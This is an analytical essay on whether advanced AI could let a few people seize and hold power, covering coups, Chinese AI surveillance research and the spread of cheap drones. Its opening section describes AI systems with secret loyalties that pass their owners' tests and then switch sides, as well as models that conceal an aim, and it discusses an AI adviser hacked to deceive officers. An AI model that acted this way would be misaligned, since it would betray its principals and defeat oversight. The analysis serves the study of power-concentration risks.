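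**Secret loyalties** require far more capable AI. A system would have to serve its official owners convincingly, pass their tests, and switch sides when its hidden master ordered it to. Forethought thinks this becomes realistic once AI does most of the work of developing new AI. The head of a company could then have one generation of systems build a hidden allegiance into the next, without involving employees who might object. By the time a defence ministry inspected the product, the allegiance could be several generations old, and the developer might be the only company with AI good enough to detect it.

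Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. But Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. It also expects detection to improve, so this route depends on whether the people hiding loyalties stay ahead of those looking for them.

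A drone's guidance software has no model of who controls it, so it can't have a secret loyalty in this sense. A supplier might still keep hidden access to equipment it had sold. The nearest case from the war in Ukraine is Elon Musk's decision to cut off the Russian army's Starlink terminals, but he did this openly and it gave him no control of any drones. With narrow systems, a disloyal supplier could more plausibly sabotage a state's weapons than use them to seize power.

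A coup by **hacking** would require autonomous weapons to be in wide use and the attacker to have a large advantage in cyber capabilities. Militaries are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but Forethought thinks their systems are not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. It expects the danger to grow if AI from a single developer designs most of an army's weapons, because the weapons could then share faults.

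Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the military's AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Disabling most of an army's machines would therefore remove much of the resistance to a coup, but the plotters would still need a force of their own.

Armies today use many types of drones with incompatible control software. This frustrates commanders, but it also provides some accidental protection because it makes it harder for anyone to take over all the drones at once. Infantry with rifles are even harder to hack, though plotters could deceive them through their communications.

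**A rapid private build-up** is the only route that does not depend on a military having already deployed AI weapons. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so somebody notices. Forethought imagines a company whose AI has replaced its employees, made years of technological progress in months and filled its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

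The secrecy in this scenario has some basis. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced AI will first exist inside the companies that develop it, where a few people could accumulate power before anyone outside notices. They analyse only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, because small, specialised ones used inside a company are in most cases less likely to pose severe risks.

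It is harder to believe that a small group could build an automated army so quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but with slower gains in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments. A company would have to test whether a new weapon could fly, hit its target and survive rain, and would need somewhere to do it. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot is about $18 an hour and could fall below $1 with mass production, but says robots need significant technological progress before they can match people at every task. If a company bought enough motors, explosives and machine tools for an army, its suppliers would also know about it.

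A less ambitious version is possible now. Forethought mentions that a head of state could abuse procurement to build a personal guard. Russia's first Molniya drones cost about $300 each, so 10,000 would cost about $3 million, and money would hardly be an obstacle. The guard would need trained crews and somewhere to practise. It would be difficult to hide, but a president might not have to hide it if he could describe it as protection against terrorists.

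With narrow AI, the plausible plot involves a leader with a small drone force and hand-picked crews. One person could seize a state without human accomplices only if AI and robots could replace soldiers completely.

### A few battalions of machines

An army can be dangerous even if it is only partly automated. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening. A few battalions of machines could not defeat the rest of a large army in open war, so their success would depend on keeping it from fighting.

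The imbalance in numbers may matter less than it seems. In Capozza's model, a group's influence on a coup depends on its weapons, its position in the chain of command and how close it is to the centre of events, and extra numbers add nothing. A hundred thousand soldiers on a distant border couldn't reach the capital in time to stop a coup that night. The relevant opponents of a machine force are therefore the human units within a few hours of the capital and whoever gives them orders.

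But machines are a poor signal of support. When a human battalion appears outside parliament, other commanders learn that its officers and soldiers were willing to join the coup, and that others may be too. A robot battalion shows only that somebody controls the robots. Suppose (with invented figures again) that a colonel outside the capital thinks there is a 10 percent chance that most of the army supports the coup. He thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a human battalion would appear if the army supported the coup, and a 10 percent chance if it did not. Seeing one raises his estimate of support to 50 percent. Robots need less support, so he might keep the 90 percent figure for them but put the chance of their appearing without the army's support at 60 percent. Seeing them would then raise his estimate only to 14 percent.

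Plotters with automated weapons don't have to worry that their own battalion will desert, as the junta in Moscow did, but an automated battalion does less than a human one to persuade anyone else to go along with the coup. The plotters might make up for this with strength, since commanders will also accept a side they dislike if it is clearly going to win. In that case the machines must be able to beat the nearby human forces, which is much harder than occupying a television station and appearing to be in control.

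Soldiers may also be more willing to fire on robots than on fellow soldiers, and robots will fire on soldiers without hesitation. Coups often end without much bloodshed because both sides are reluctant to kill their compatriots. The Japanese generals, for example, took three days to end the Tokyo revolt because they wanted to avoid a violent showdown in the city centre. Forces that mix soldiers and robots could therefore make coups bloodier, and plotters who expected this might be less inclined to start one.

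AI could do more for the plotters by deceiving the human units than by fighting them. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters with advanced cyber capabilities hack it, and it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would work like the captured radio station in Singh's theory, except that each officer would hear the news from a source he consults every day. The plan's weakness is that officers could still get other news by telephone. Orbach thinks it next to impossible to control every channel of information in a modern country, and Erdogan needed only one to rally resistance to the coup attempt against him.

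A sitting president has a large advantage over other plotters because he benefits when people carry on as usual. A general who attacks the government has to convince everyone that he is now in charge. If the president is behind the attack, officers who stay in their barracks and clerks who turn up for work the next morning are already doing what he wants. He needs active help only with orders that soldiers would refuse, such as clearing the parliament, and a small force of automated weapons could be enough for those.

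Davidson told AXRP that self-coups also look more likely than military coups in established democracies. His main example is Venezuela, where the head of state removed checks on his power one by one over many years, so there is no clear date when democracy ended. A leader who does this may need force only at the end, when he may already have appointed the generals. Using force earlier is riskier, because he would fail if commanders near the capital decided that an attack on parliament had ended his authority and were able to tell one another quickly.

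## Can a few people control a population with AI surveillance and force?

A coup can succeed if a few hundred officers don't intervene for a night, but a ruler has to control millions of people every day for years. AI already helps governments find and follow their opponents, but China, the best-documented case, still uses a huge number of people to do it. It is much more doubtful whether machines could make a hostile population work and pay taxes.

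### The labour behind surveillance

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how many people it took to run surveillance mostly by hand. It had 91,000 full-time officers, about one for every 170 inhabitants, as well as informers. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whose figures appear in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), calculates that China would need 8.4 million secret police to match that ratio. He thinks China's main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000, or one for every 14,000 people.

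The 100,000 agents do not include the Ministry of State Security, China's 2 million uniformed police or informants, so the figure doesn't show that cameras and software have replaced 99 percent of the Stasi. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that the most general type of informant probably makes up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. The estimate is rough, since he pieced it together from local government yearbooks, and an unpaid informant surely does much less than a Stasi officer. Still, a few people could not run such a system by themselves.

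According to Pei, Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation. Two blacklists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. Local officials and informants do most of the work of checking where these people are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, the authorities may assign five people to watch one target. If all 2 million uniformed police did nothing else, they could watch 400,000 people this way, or about 3 to 5 percent of those on the blacklists.

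Cameras mostly show what people do in public, and people can wear masks or leave their phones at home. The technology also creates work, such as regularly cleaning the facial recognition cameras. *Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2023) describes data workers whom Shenzhen has recruited since 2013 to supply its "Smart Brain" with new data every day, partly to keep track of migrants from elsewhere in China.

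### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that AI suppresses protest. They matched 9,267 reports of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition. In a 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

Police in prefectures (regions below the province) bought more facial recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter.

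This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. If police buy AI where they expect trouble, places with more AI may have more protests even if AI prevents some of them. The researchers therefore used the weather, which the police cannot control. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, some kinds of local weather make unrest more likely. The question was whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. Leaving out smaller terms, their estimate is

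$$U = 0.92\,W - 0.23\,(W \times A)$$

where $U$ is unrest, $W$ is how much the weather favours it, and $A$ is the amount of AI the police have bought, all in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, $A$ is 0, and one unit of protest weather raises unrest by 0.92. If $A$ is 1, the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest.

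The standard error on the AI estimate is about half the estimate, so the true reduction in unrest could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. But AI that banks, schools and hospitals bought had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the idea that unrest fell simply because some local governments were better run or keener on technology.

Pei objects more generally that research on high-tech surveillance relies heavily on procurement records, which show what governments buy but very little about how they use it. We can't tell from a contract whether a system helped police find the organiser of a protest or just frightened people who knew the system existed. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

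Their result on police staffing bears most directly on premise 3, that machines can replace the people rulers have needed. A year after police bought facial recognition, they hired significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Software seems to have replaced some patrol officers, but people still had to study its output and make arrests.

The purchases also helped improve the technology. AI companies had produced about 49 percent more software within two years of winning a first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can therefore buy tools that China's police helped pay for. But Pei points out that they cannot buy an organisation like the Communist Party, which can recruit so many informants because it reaches into workplaces and neighbourhoods.

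Studies of surveillance and protest in China have produced conflicting results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a 2026 conference, suggests an explanation, which is that visible cameras lead people to restrain themselves or gather elsewhere, while algorithms identify people so that the authorities can intervene. This fits the finding that cameras reduced unrest only when police also had facial recognition.

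### More arrests and less welfare

Better information about opponents can also lead a government to spend less on everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who can't tell determined opponents from people with mild complaints may spend money on welfare for all, which gives those with mild complaints less reason to join a protest. If the dictator can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

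Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system. Its first phase, completed in 2005, connected population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, so they don't have to watch the station, but they still have to send officers to stop the journey.

Some places completed the first phase before others, so Xu could compare how their spending changed. Spending on public security rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties with a completed system, depending on the method. In one comparison, these counties spent 28.8 million yuan more on security and 30.7 million less on welfare than they otherwise would have. Their welfare spending grew more slowly than elsewhere, though it did not necessarily fall.

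The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. The cameras led to about 0.1 more arrests of political activists per county each year, almost doubling the average of 0.13. The data cover 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 and come from human rights organisations, which can't know of every case. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents may have learned to hide.

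Much of this system predates police use of modern facial recognition, so it is weak evidence about AI. It also doesn't show that surveillance saves labour, since security budgets rose. The results are more relevant to premise 2, that people's power to refuse has restrained rulers. Xu's theory implies that people got more welfare simply because they might protest, and that they lost some of this influence when police could identify likely protest leaders.

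### Watching the watchers

A government's own employees can undermine surveillance by doing their jobs badly. In Chinese cities, grid workers each monitor the households in a small area. A tired or sympathetic worker can skip a patrol and report that all is well.

The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes how cities now use surveillance to prevent protests. The sociologist Han Zhang and his team studied 51,611 government contracts for surveillance of the public and of frontline workers. Grid workers have to carry phones that track their movements and have to upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Zhang found that protests decreased in cities that monitored grid workers digitally. The decrease was statistically significant, so it was unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have been small.

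A city that tracks its grid workers may need as many of them as before, but it depends less on their goodwill. Workers can refuse much more safely by skipping a patrol or looking away than by openly disobeying an order, and tracking makes this quiet refusal harder. Premise 2 could therefore become false for a state that still needs millions of employees, even if premise 3 is false. But someone has to use the tracking data to reward and punish people, and supervisors can neglect their work too.

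Watching officials may also protect a dictator more than watching the public does. Pei thinks only insiders plausibly threaten Xi Jinping's rule today. Xu suggests digital surveillance could reduce the risk of a military takeover, because a dictator who can stop protests early relies less on the army.

The effect of surveillance on ordinary people may wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that people in China follow everyday rules more closely under surveillance, partly because they also watch one another, but that the effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and reconsider how risky it is to disobey. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, in which knowing that the state wanted to use surveillance for repression made people less supportive of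 surveillance. People living under a dictatorship may hide their views from researchers, so the true loss of support could be larger.

### How much hostility can a ruler handle?

Pei says Chinese surveillance works relatively well when it has few targets. He thinks the system could be overwhelmed if a long economic slump drove another 1 percent of the population to protest. A slump would also leave local governments, which pay for about 85 percent of domestic security spending, with less money to maintain the system.

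A simple formula shows why the number of opponents matters so much. Let $N$ be the population, $h$ the share of people who are hostile enough to need watching, and $m$ the number of staff and informants needed for each of them. The ruler then needs

$$S = m \times h \times N$$

people. With a population of 1.4 billion and 1 percent hostile, China would need 14 million people if $m$ is 1, which is roughly the ratio of informants to blacklisted people in Pei's estimates. If 10 percent were hostile, it would need 140 million. Software could bring the number back down to 14 million only if it let each person watch ten times as many opponents.

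The formula probably understates the problem. When hostility is widespread, neighbours stop informing and start hiding people, so $m$ rises along with $h$. Existing surveillance therefore works best for a government that most people at least tolerate.

### Can robots replace consent?

The 2026 essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that $m$ could fall so low that a ruler would hardly need to care about $h$. Besides obeying orders that people would refuse, machines could find and kill dissenters cheaply. Control of automated infrastructure could matter more to the ruler than taxes from a large workforce. The essay compares autonomous weapons to the old imperial practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that the police are more willing to be brutal.

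One reader objected that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government has a right to rule them, and that an occupier who fails at this gets almost nothing out of a modern economy. Another reader answered that robots would only need to secure mines and other resources for building more robots. The first reader replied that no practical number of robots could protect the mines from a truly hostile population, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone.

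Suppose robots guard a mine's 10-kilometre fence at ten machines per kilometre, or 100 machines in total (the figures are invented). If a 500-kilometre railway carries the ore to a port, guarding it at the same density takes another 5,000. The mine also needs electricity, water and spare parts, and saboteurs need to find only one gap. The critic therefore seems right about rulers whose wealth is spread across a country. The argument is weaker when the ruler has an oil field on the coast, or drones that can follow saboteurs home.

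A third reader thought the two sides mostly agreed about how occupations work and differed over the ruler's willingness to kill. AI could make mass killing easier, because soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in a massacre and an obedient machine would not refuse. But a ruler who killed his workers would destroy much of his income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of national income in the United States at about 60 percent. A ruler therefore loses the least income from mass killing when the victims produce little that he wants, or when machines can already do their work.

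The critic believes that occupations have so far worked only with a dense presence of riflemen and police. Planners often express this density as security personnel per thousand inhabitants, but the ratio alone is a poor guide to control. The Stasi had about 6 full-time officers per thousand people, while China has about 1.4 uniformed police per thousand. Yet East Germany's government fell in 1989, when large crowds protested and the Soviet Union would no longer use its army to save it. The ratio also counts all personnel equally, whether or not they speak the local language and know whom to ask for information. In Algeria, France used local recruits alongside its own troops, and a patrol robot would be a poor substitute for people who knew the area.

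Governments that shoot at protesters risk having to fight an occupation at home. The same critic estimates that they lose such fights 5 to 20 percent of the time, but gives no source. If the estimate is right, a ruler who fights five has a 23 to 67 percent chance of losing at least one. Conceding may therefore be safer than shooting, even for a ruler with a large army. Robots would change this calculation if they made the government less likely to lose, but no government has yet tried to put down a national uprising with robots.

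### States that can do without taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* explains how a state could come to need its people less without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their people partly because they needed taxes, labour and military service from them. If AI did most of the work in the economy, taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on workers. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from ordinary people's wages and spending. It would lose that revenue if everyone stopped working and paying, but if a few AI companies supplied the 80 percent instead, it would lose only 20 percent.

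Automation could also weaken the restraint that soldiers and police place on a government, since they may refuse orders or turn against it if it harms the people they come from. Kulveit and colleagues add that advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government, so protesters might never learn whether soldiers would side with them.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely more on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, than on taxes. Their citizens have less reason to take part in politics, and their rulers can pay elites and the military to stay loyal. This supports the claim that a state becomes less responsive to its people when it doesn't need their money. But rulers who have to pay for the military's loyalty still depend on soldiers. A ruler with oil revenue and automated guards would need far fewer people than the ruler of any existing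 oil state does.

Oil revenue doesn't always lead to rule by a few. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The danger may therefore be greater in countries where power is concentrated before AI makes workers less necessary. An oil state can sell to foreigners and neglect its own people, but if AI replaced workers everywhere, companies would have to find customers who could still pay. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

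Redistribution could end poverty but leave people with less power. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for their living even though it no longer needs their work. They would then have to rely on elections and courts for protection, but the government would have less to lose by weakening both.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and they assume AI that can do most human work. They also think power may pass to AI systems instead of a small group of people, as companies and states compete to automate more decisions. Their paper therefore supports premises 1 to 3 better than it supports premise 4, that a few people can command the machines.

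### What narrow AI can do now

Narrow AI already helps governments control people they have singled out. Software can find a face in a crowd and show supervisors which employees skipped a patrol. The Golden Shield's ticket alerts show that even ordinary databases can help police stop someone from traveling.

Governments can also punish people without sending the police. Xu recounts that in 2004 Venezuela's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office, and used software called Maisanta to distribute their names throughout the bureaucracy. The earnings of those on the list fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This took no AI, but it did need officials willing to use the list. AI that reads private messages could create a similar list without waiting for people to declare their opposition.

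Venezuela was still holding competitive elections at the time, whereas the studies of facial recognition and grid workers all come from a one-party state. Democracies can buy similar tools, but their courts, legislatures and voters can restrict how police use them. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed secret US government surveillance, Congress restricted the collection of phone data. These checks are strongest before a leader controls the legislature and the courts.

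Narrow AI would be much less effective at suppressing a general strike. The police could use cameras and phone records to identify every train driver who stayed at home, and arrest some of them as a warning. But if most drivers continued to strike, arresting them all would also keep the trains from running.

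## Do cheap drones concentrate force or spread it?

Cheap drones have given hundreds of armed groups new power to destroy, but those groups still struggle to defeat a well-supplied army or to govern. This weakens but doesn't refute premise 4, which says that a few people can command the new weapons and that others cannot match them. A ruler can stay in power despite attacks by opponents who can't replace him.

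### Orwell's rule

George Orwell proposed in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that ages of expensive or complicated weapons tend to be despotic, while cheap and simple weapons give ordinary people a chance. He thought tanks, battleships and bombers favoured tyrants, and that rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades favoured democracy. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

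Orwell considered which countries could make a weapon as well as what it cost. The breech-loading rifle was fairly complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it easily, so even Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for independence, sometimes successfully. The atomic bomb needed an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. He therefore expected a few superstates that could not conquer one another and whose subjects had lost all power to revolt.

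Orwell's rule has a mixed record, since muskets came long before mass voting and several democracies have survived with nuclear weapons. But he allowed for exceptions, and his tests are still useful for judging drones. They are how much a weapon costs, how hard it is to make, and whether there is a defence against it.

A small attack drone costs about as much as a rifle. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, estimates that the drone costs about $500 and that a module to guide it through the last part of its flight costs about another $500. Whether rebels can manufacture drones themselves is less clear, since a rebel workshop can assemble one but usually has to buy the motors, batteries and chips. Whether a group's drones can be countered depends on whom it is fighting.

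### Rebels and the army in Myanmar

The conflict monitor ACLED found that 469 non-state groups attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) reports that even as drones spread, government forces took part in 74 percent of the world's violent events that year, the highest share in six years of global records.

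Myanmar is the longest test of what rebels can do with cheap drones. After the army overthrew the elected government in 2021, its opponents had few guns and no aircraft, so they adapted camera drones and farm drones. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts more than 2,100 drone attacks by resistance groups in over 600 places. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) reports that these groups took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. It also cites a BBC estimate that the army had stable control of only 21 percent of the country by the end of that year.

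Drones did not achieve this alone, since foot soldiers still had to take the towns. Arnold points out that the resistance had wide public support, and that the most successful offensive came from three ethnic armies, which had fought long insurgencies.

The army then countered the rebels' drones by getting training from China and Russia, building up its own drone force and putting jammers in almost all its major bases. One small group lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. In September 2024 the army also asked China to stop drone parts from reaching the rebels. A farm drone that cost $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025, so a group with $100,000 could buy 16 instead of 33. ACLED attributes the increase partly to inflation and a weaker currency, and partly to China's closure of some border crossings.

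By December 2025 Myanmar's army was regaining territory with mass infantry attacks and 19 models of drone, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025). Conventional air strikes were still its most common tactic. The rebels also had drones, but DVB, a Burmese news outlet, reports that they lacked the jammers and air defences to stop the army's drones.

Another reason the army wanted drones was that its soldiers were deserting and conscription brought in too few replacements. ACLED thinks drones helped make up for this shortage. So drones, which first helped an uprising, later helped an unpopular junta fight with fewer willing soldiers, as premise 3 predicts.

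### Weaker states, and gangs

Armed groups have done better where governments cannot counter their drones. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) studied 245 drone incidents in West and Central Africa and found that defenders used anti-drone systems in only ten. In April 2026 separatists and jihadists used drones and ground fighters to seize parts of Kidal, a city in northern Mali.

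The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles from late 2023. Many companies sent their ships around Africa instead, and American and British air strikes did not quickly end the attacks. The Houthis had disrupted world trade without defeating a navy. ADF Magazine reports that they are now working on drones with al-Shabaab and Islamic State in Somalia. Syrian rebels also flew drones in the offensive that brought down Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, but many of his soldiers gave up with little fighting, so drones can explain only part of that victory.

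In Latin America the main users are criminals and guerrillas. Amaya reports in *Haiti among nations using drones for organised* that ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events there since 2018, more than 72 percent of them since January 2025. In Colombia, attacks rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025 by ACLED's count, as cited in The Guardian, and from 61 to 333 by the defence ministry's.

Colombian groups mostly attack the security forces. Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026) reports that criminals in Mexico have used drones in 17 of the 32 states, mainly against people living in disputed territory. Orwell assumed that cheap weapons would go to the weak. A cartel is weaker than the Mexican army but much stronger than a village, so cheap drones may let a few armed men rule the villagers.

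So far these drones have killed few people relative to the number of attacks. One study counted 221 armed-drone incidents by Mexican criminal groups from 2021 to 2025. AND Magazine's *The Cartel Drones Are Coming North* reports that 27 of them were deadly, with 77 deaths in all. In October 2025 a gang in Rio de Janeiro dropped explosives from drones on a raiding force of 2,500 police and soldiers, which made the raid more dangerous for them but did not stop it.

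### Killing without choosing

Nearly all this evidence concerns drones that people pilot. Choussat thinks autonomy will make small groups much more dangerous, because killing at random is easier to automate than fighting. A drone on a battlefield has to distinguish enemies from friends and real targets from decoys, and for now this takes a person. An attacker who doesn't care whom he kills doesn't need that judgement. Choussat therefore believes drones for indiscriminate attacks need little or no new technology, and that ethics and better military uses for the money hold them back more than engineering does.

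He expects the United States and China to build fully autonomous drones first but to gain little from them, since both already have nuclear weapons. A government without nuclear weapons could deter a stronger country by threatening mass killing with them, and terrorists could buy drones, smuggle them or get them from a friendly state. Drones would be hard to restrict because their parts are ordinary consumer goods and they have many legitimate uses.

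The argument that random killing requires less judgement is sound. The claim about readiness is harder to assess because it is a forecast about engineering, and Choussat himself concedes that cheap swarms of killer drones may take 5, 10 or 15 years to become widely available. A group also needs enough drones, and Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of them, more than a lack of skill, probably holds back the groups they studied.

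If Choussat is right about rogue states, the spread of drones to more countries could concentrate power within them. A dictator who could threaten European cities with drones might deter the kind of help that NATO gave Libya's rebels, and his opponents would then face his army alone. Delina Goxho (2026), a security researcher, notes that cheap drones have spread to states that previously had none as well as to armed groups. The number of new owners is therefore a poor measure of whether ordinary people have gained power.

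### Falling prices

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an earlier essay by Choussat, argues more broadly that AI could make some weapons easier to obtain by supplying the expertise needed to build them. This applies to weapons that are difficult to build mainly because the builder lacks expertise, and more people could use AI to build them as it became cheaper. Other weapons, such as nuclear weapons, require expensive materials and facilities regardless of the builder's expertise.

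The sequel, *How powerful AIs get cheap*, explains the fall in price. Better algorithms need less computing to reach a given level of ability, and the computing gets cheaper too. If the price halves every $h$ years, a system that costs $C_0$ today will cost

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

after $t$ years. With invented figures, a system that costs $10 billion now and halves in price every year would cost about $10 million in ten years. Someone who steals the finished software, or downloads it after an open release, pays far less.

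Choussat compares this with encryption. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000, about $1 million in today's money, for each of its codebreaking machines. Governments kept a near-monopoly on encryption for decades, until personal computers became powerful enough to run it. He thinks this turned out well because encryption mostly protects people, but that it could be disastrous for governments to lose control of AI in the same way.

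The formula describes a fixed level of ability, but the leading developers keep improving their systems. By the time a militia can afford today's best system, a rich government will have a much better one. This may make little difference if the militia wants to kill civilians, who will be no harder to kill than they are now. But to overthrow the government, it has to beat whatever the army owns by then. Falling prices therefore spread the ability to cause destruction more reliably than the ability to defeat a government.

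### Who can supply a fleet

Software is also easier to copy than a battery. A rebel group that gets hold of an army's guidance software still needs drones to run it on, and has to replace those it loses. It also needs trained crews, maintenance and bases close enough to the fighting, which allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* lists among the conditions for using military drones well.

Few countries can make everything they need. Producers in nine African countries supply only about 12 percent of Africa's drone market, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*. China's share depends on the component: it supplied under 9 percent of the AI-related parts found in Russian drones, but it makes the V2U's motors and batteries. No country controls every part of an AI-guided drone, though one that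 controls an essential part can do a lot of damage by withholding it.

Large armies may also have an advantage in data. Software that recognises targets has to be trained on examples, and Ukraine's army collects video of every hit its units report. A group that carries out 50 attacks a year cannot gather a comparable collection, but it may not need to if it can buy or steal software that a larger army has already trained.

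Supply controls also have gaps. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and improvised production. China's restrictions helped double the price of a farm drone but did not end the trade.

### Attack and defence at Gao

On 11 March 2026, separatists sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes report that a Russian Tor missile system intercepted most of the first wave but failed against the second. Mondaq's *How Latin America's Security Landscape Is Being Transformed By Drones* reports that criminal groups in Latin America pay $600 to $1,200 for a drone. At that price, 25 drones would cost $15,000 to $30,000. The separatists may have paid more, but an air-defence missile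 costs far more than a small drone.

Even a superpower can spend far more to stop a drone than the drone costs. Choussat says the United States is spending millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds, Iranian attack drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, over the Strait of Hormuz. If an interception costs $2 million and the drone $50,000, the defender pays 40 times as much as the attacker. To keep up while spending the same share of its income, the defender would need an economy 40 times as large.

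A defender should still fire if the interceptor costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. Let $c$ be the cost of an interception, $p$ the chance that the drone would otherwise hit, and $V$ the value of the target. If the interception is sure to work, it is worth the money when

$$c < pV$$

Suppose a $1,000 drone has a 25 percent chance of destroying a $20 million aircraft. The expected loss is $5 million, so it is worth firing a $1 million interceptor to stop the drone, even though the interceptor costs a thousand times as much. It is not worth firing the same interceptor to protect a $30,000 truck. A government can therefore keep defending its palace and main airbase long after defending every road has become too expensive, so cheap drones may leave a ruler protected but not his subjects.

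### Many who can destroy, few who can govern

Cheap drones can spread force and concentrate it at the same time, because destroying and governing need different resources. Suppose 100 groups want power, and cheap drones cut the cost of carrying out serious attacks from $1 million to $100,000. The number of groups that can afford to attack might rise from 20 to 60. If governing and defending a country costs $1 billion, perhaps only two of them can govern.

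Cheap drones might also reduce $G$ by replacing some guards and patrols. But when 60 groups can attack, a government has to protect more power stations, ministers and bridges, so $G$ may rise as $D$ falls.

Myanmar shows that this can end with nobody in full control. ACLED reports that the army still destroys clinics, markets and schools from the air in the large parts of the country it cannot hold, which makes it hard for the resistance to build a lasting administration there. The resistance has lost its advantage in drones, yet in February 2026 a drone damaged an airliner about to take off from Myitkyina, according to Stratsea's *Myanmar's Drone War*. Nobody claimed responsibility. NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions, saw a similar pattern in four other conflicts, where drone campaigns tended to bring tactical advantage without a political settlement.

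A society can escape rule by a few and still be a terrible place to live. Orwell wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralised police state, or it might have plunged the world back into barbarism.

### The case for a monopoly

People who fear sixty armed groups may accept one very powerful government, and Choussat's essays lead to this conclusion. *AI and Cheap Weapons* ends with a promise of policies to keep weapons capabilities "monopolized", and in the comments on the sequel he argues that a government can't regulate anything unless it keeps its monopoly on force. He prefers a single, state-controlled superintelligence project to several competing ones, because competition would leave too many people with AI that can design cheap weapons.

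He knows that such a government could abuse its power, and he wants to make it "coup-proof". His model is the control of nuclear weapons, where a long and complex chain of command makes it difficult for any one person to misuse them. This is a serious answer, but it depends on needing many people's cooperation, and AI could do their work. A government that wanted to keep this protection would have to keep people in jobs that machines could do, while telling the public that it needed to act quickly against terrorists.

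Dictators can use the same justification. Myanmar's junta reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold or imported goods that could serve as drone parts. A democracy might pass a similar law to stop terrorists, but in Myanmar the order helped the junta disarm its opponents. Controls on drones do not always concentrate power this way. A law that licensed drones and let courts and legislators inspect the army's fleet would restrict both terrorists and the government.

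The spread of drones also makes the "small group" in the argument more likely to be people who already run a state than a few conspirators. Conspirators with a warehouse full of drones could kill a president, but they would then face an army and perhaps dozens of other groups with their own drones. A state's rulers can ban private drones, buy jammers and import parts openly, and each attack by someone else gives them a reason to do more of all three.

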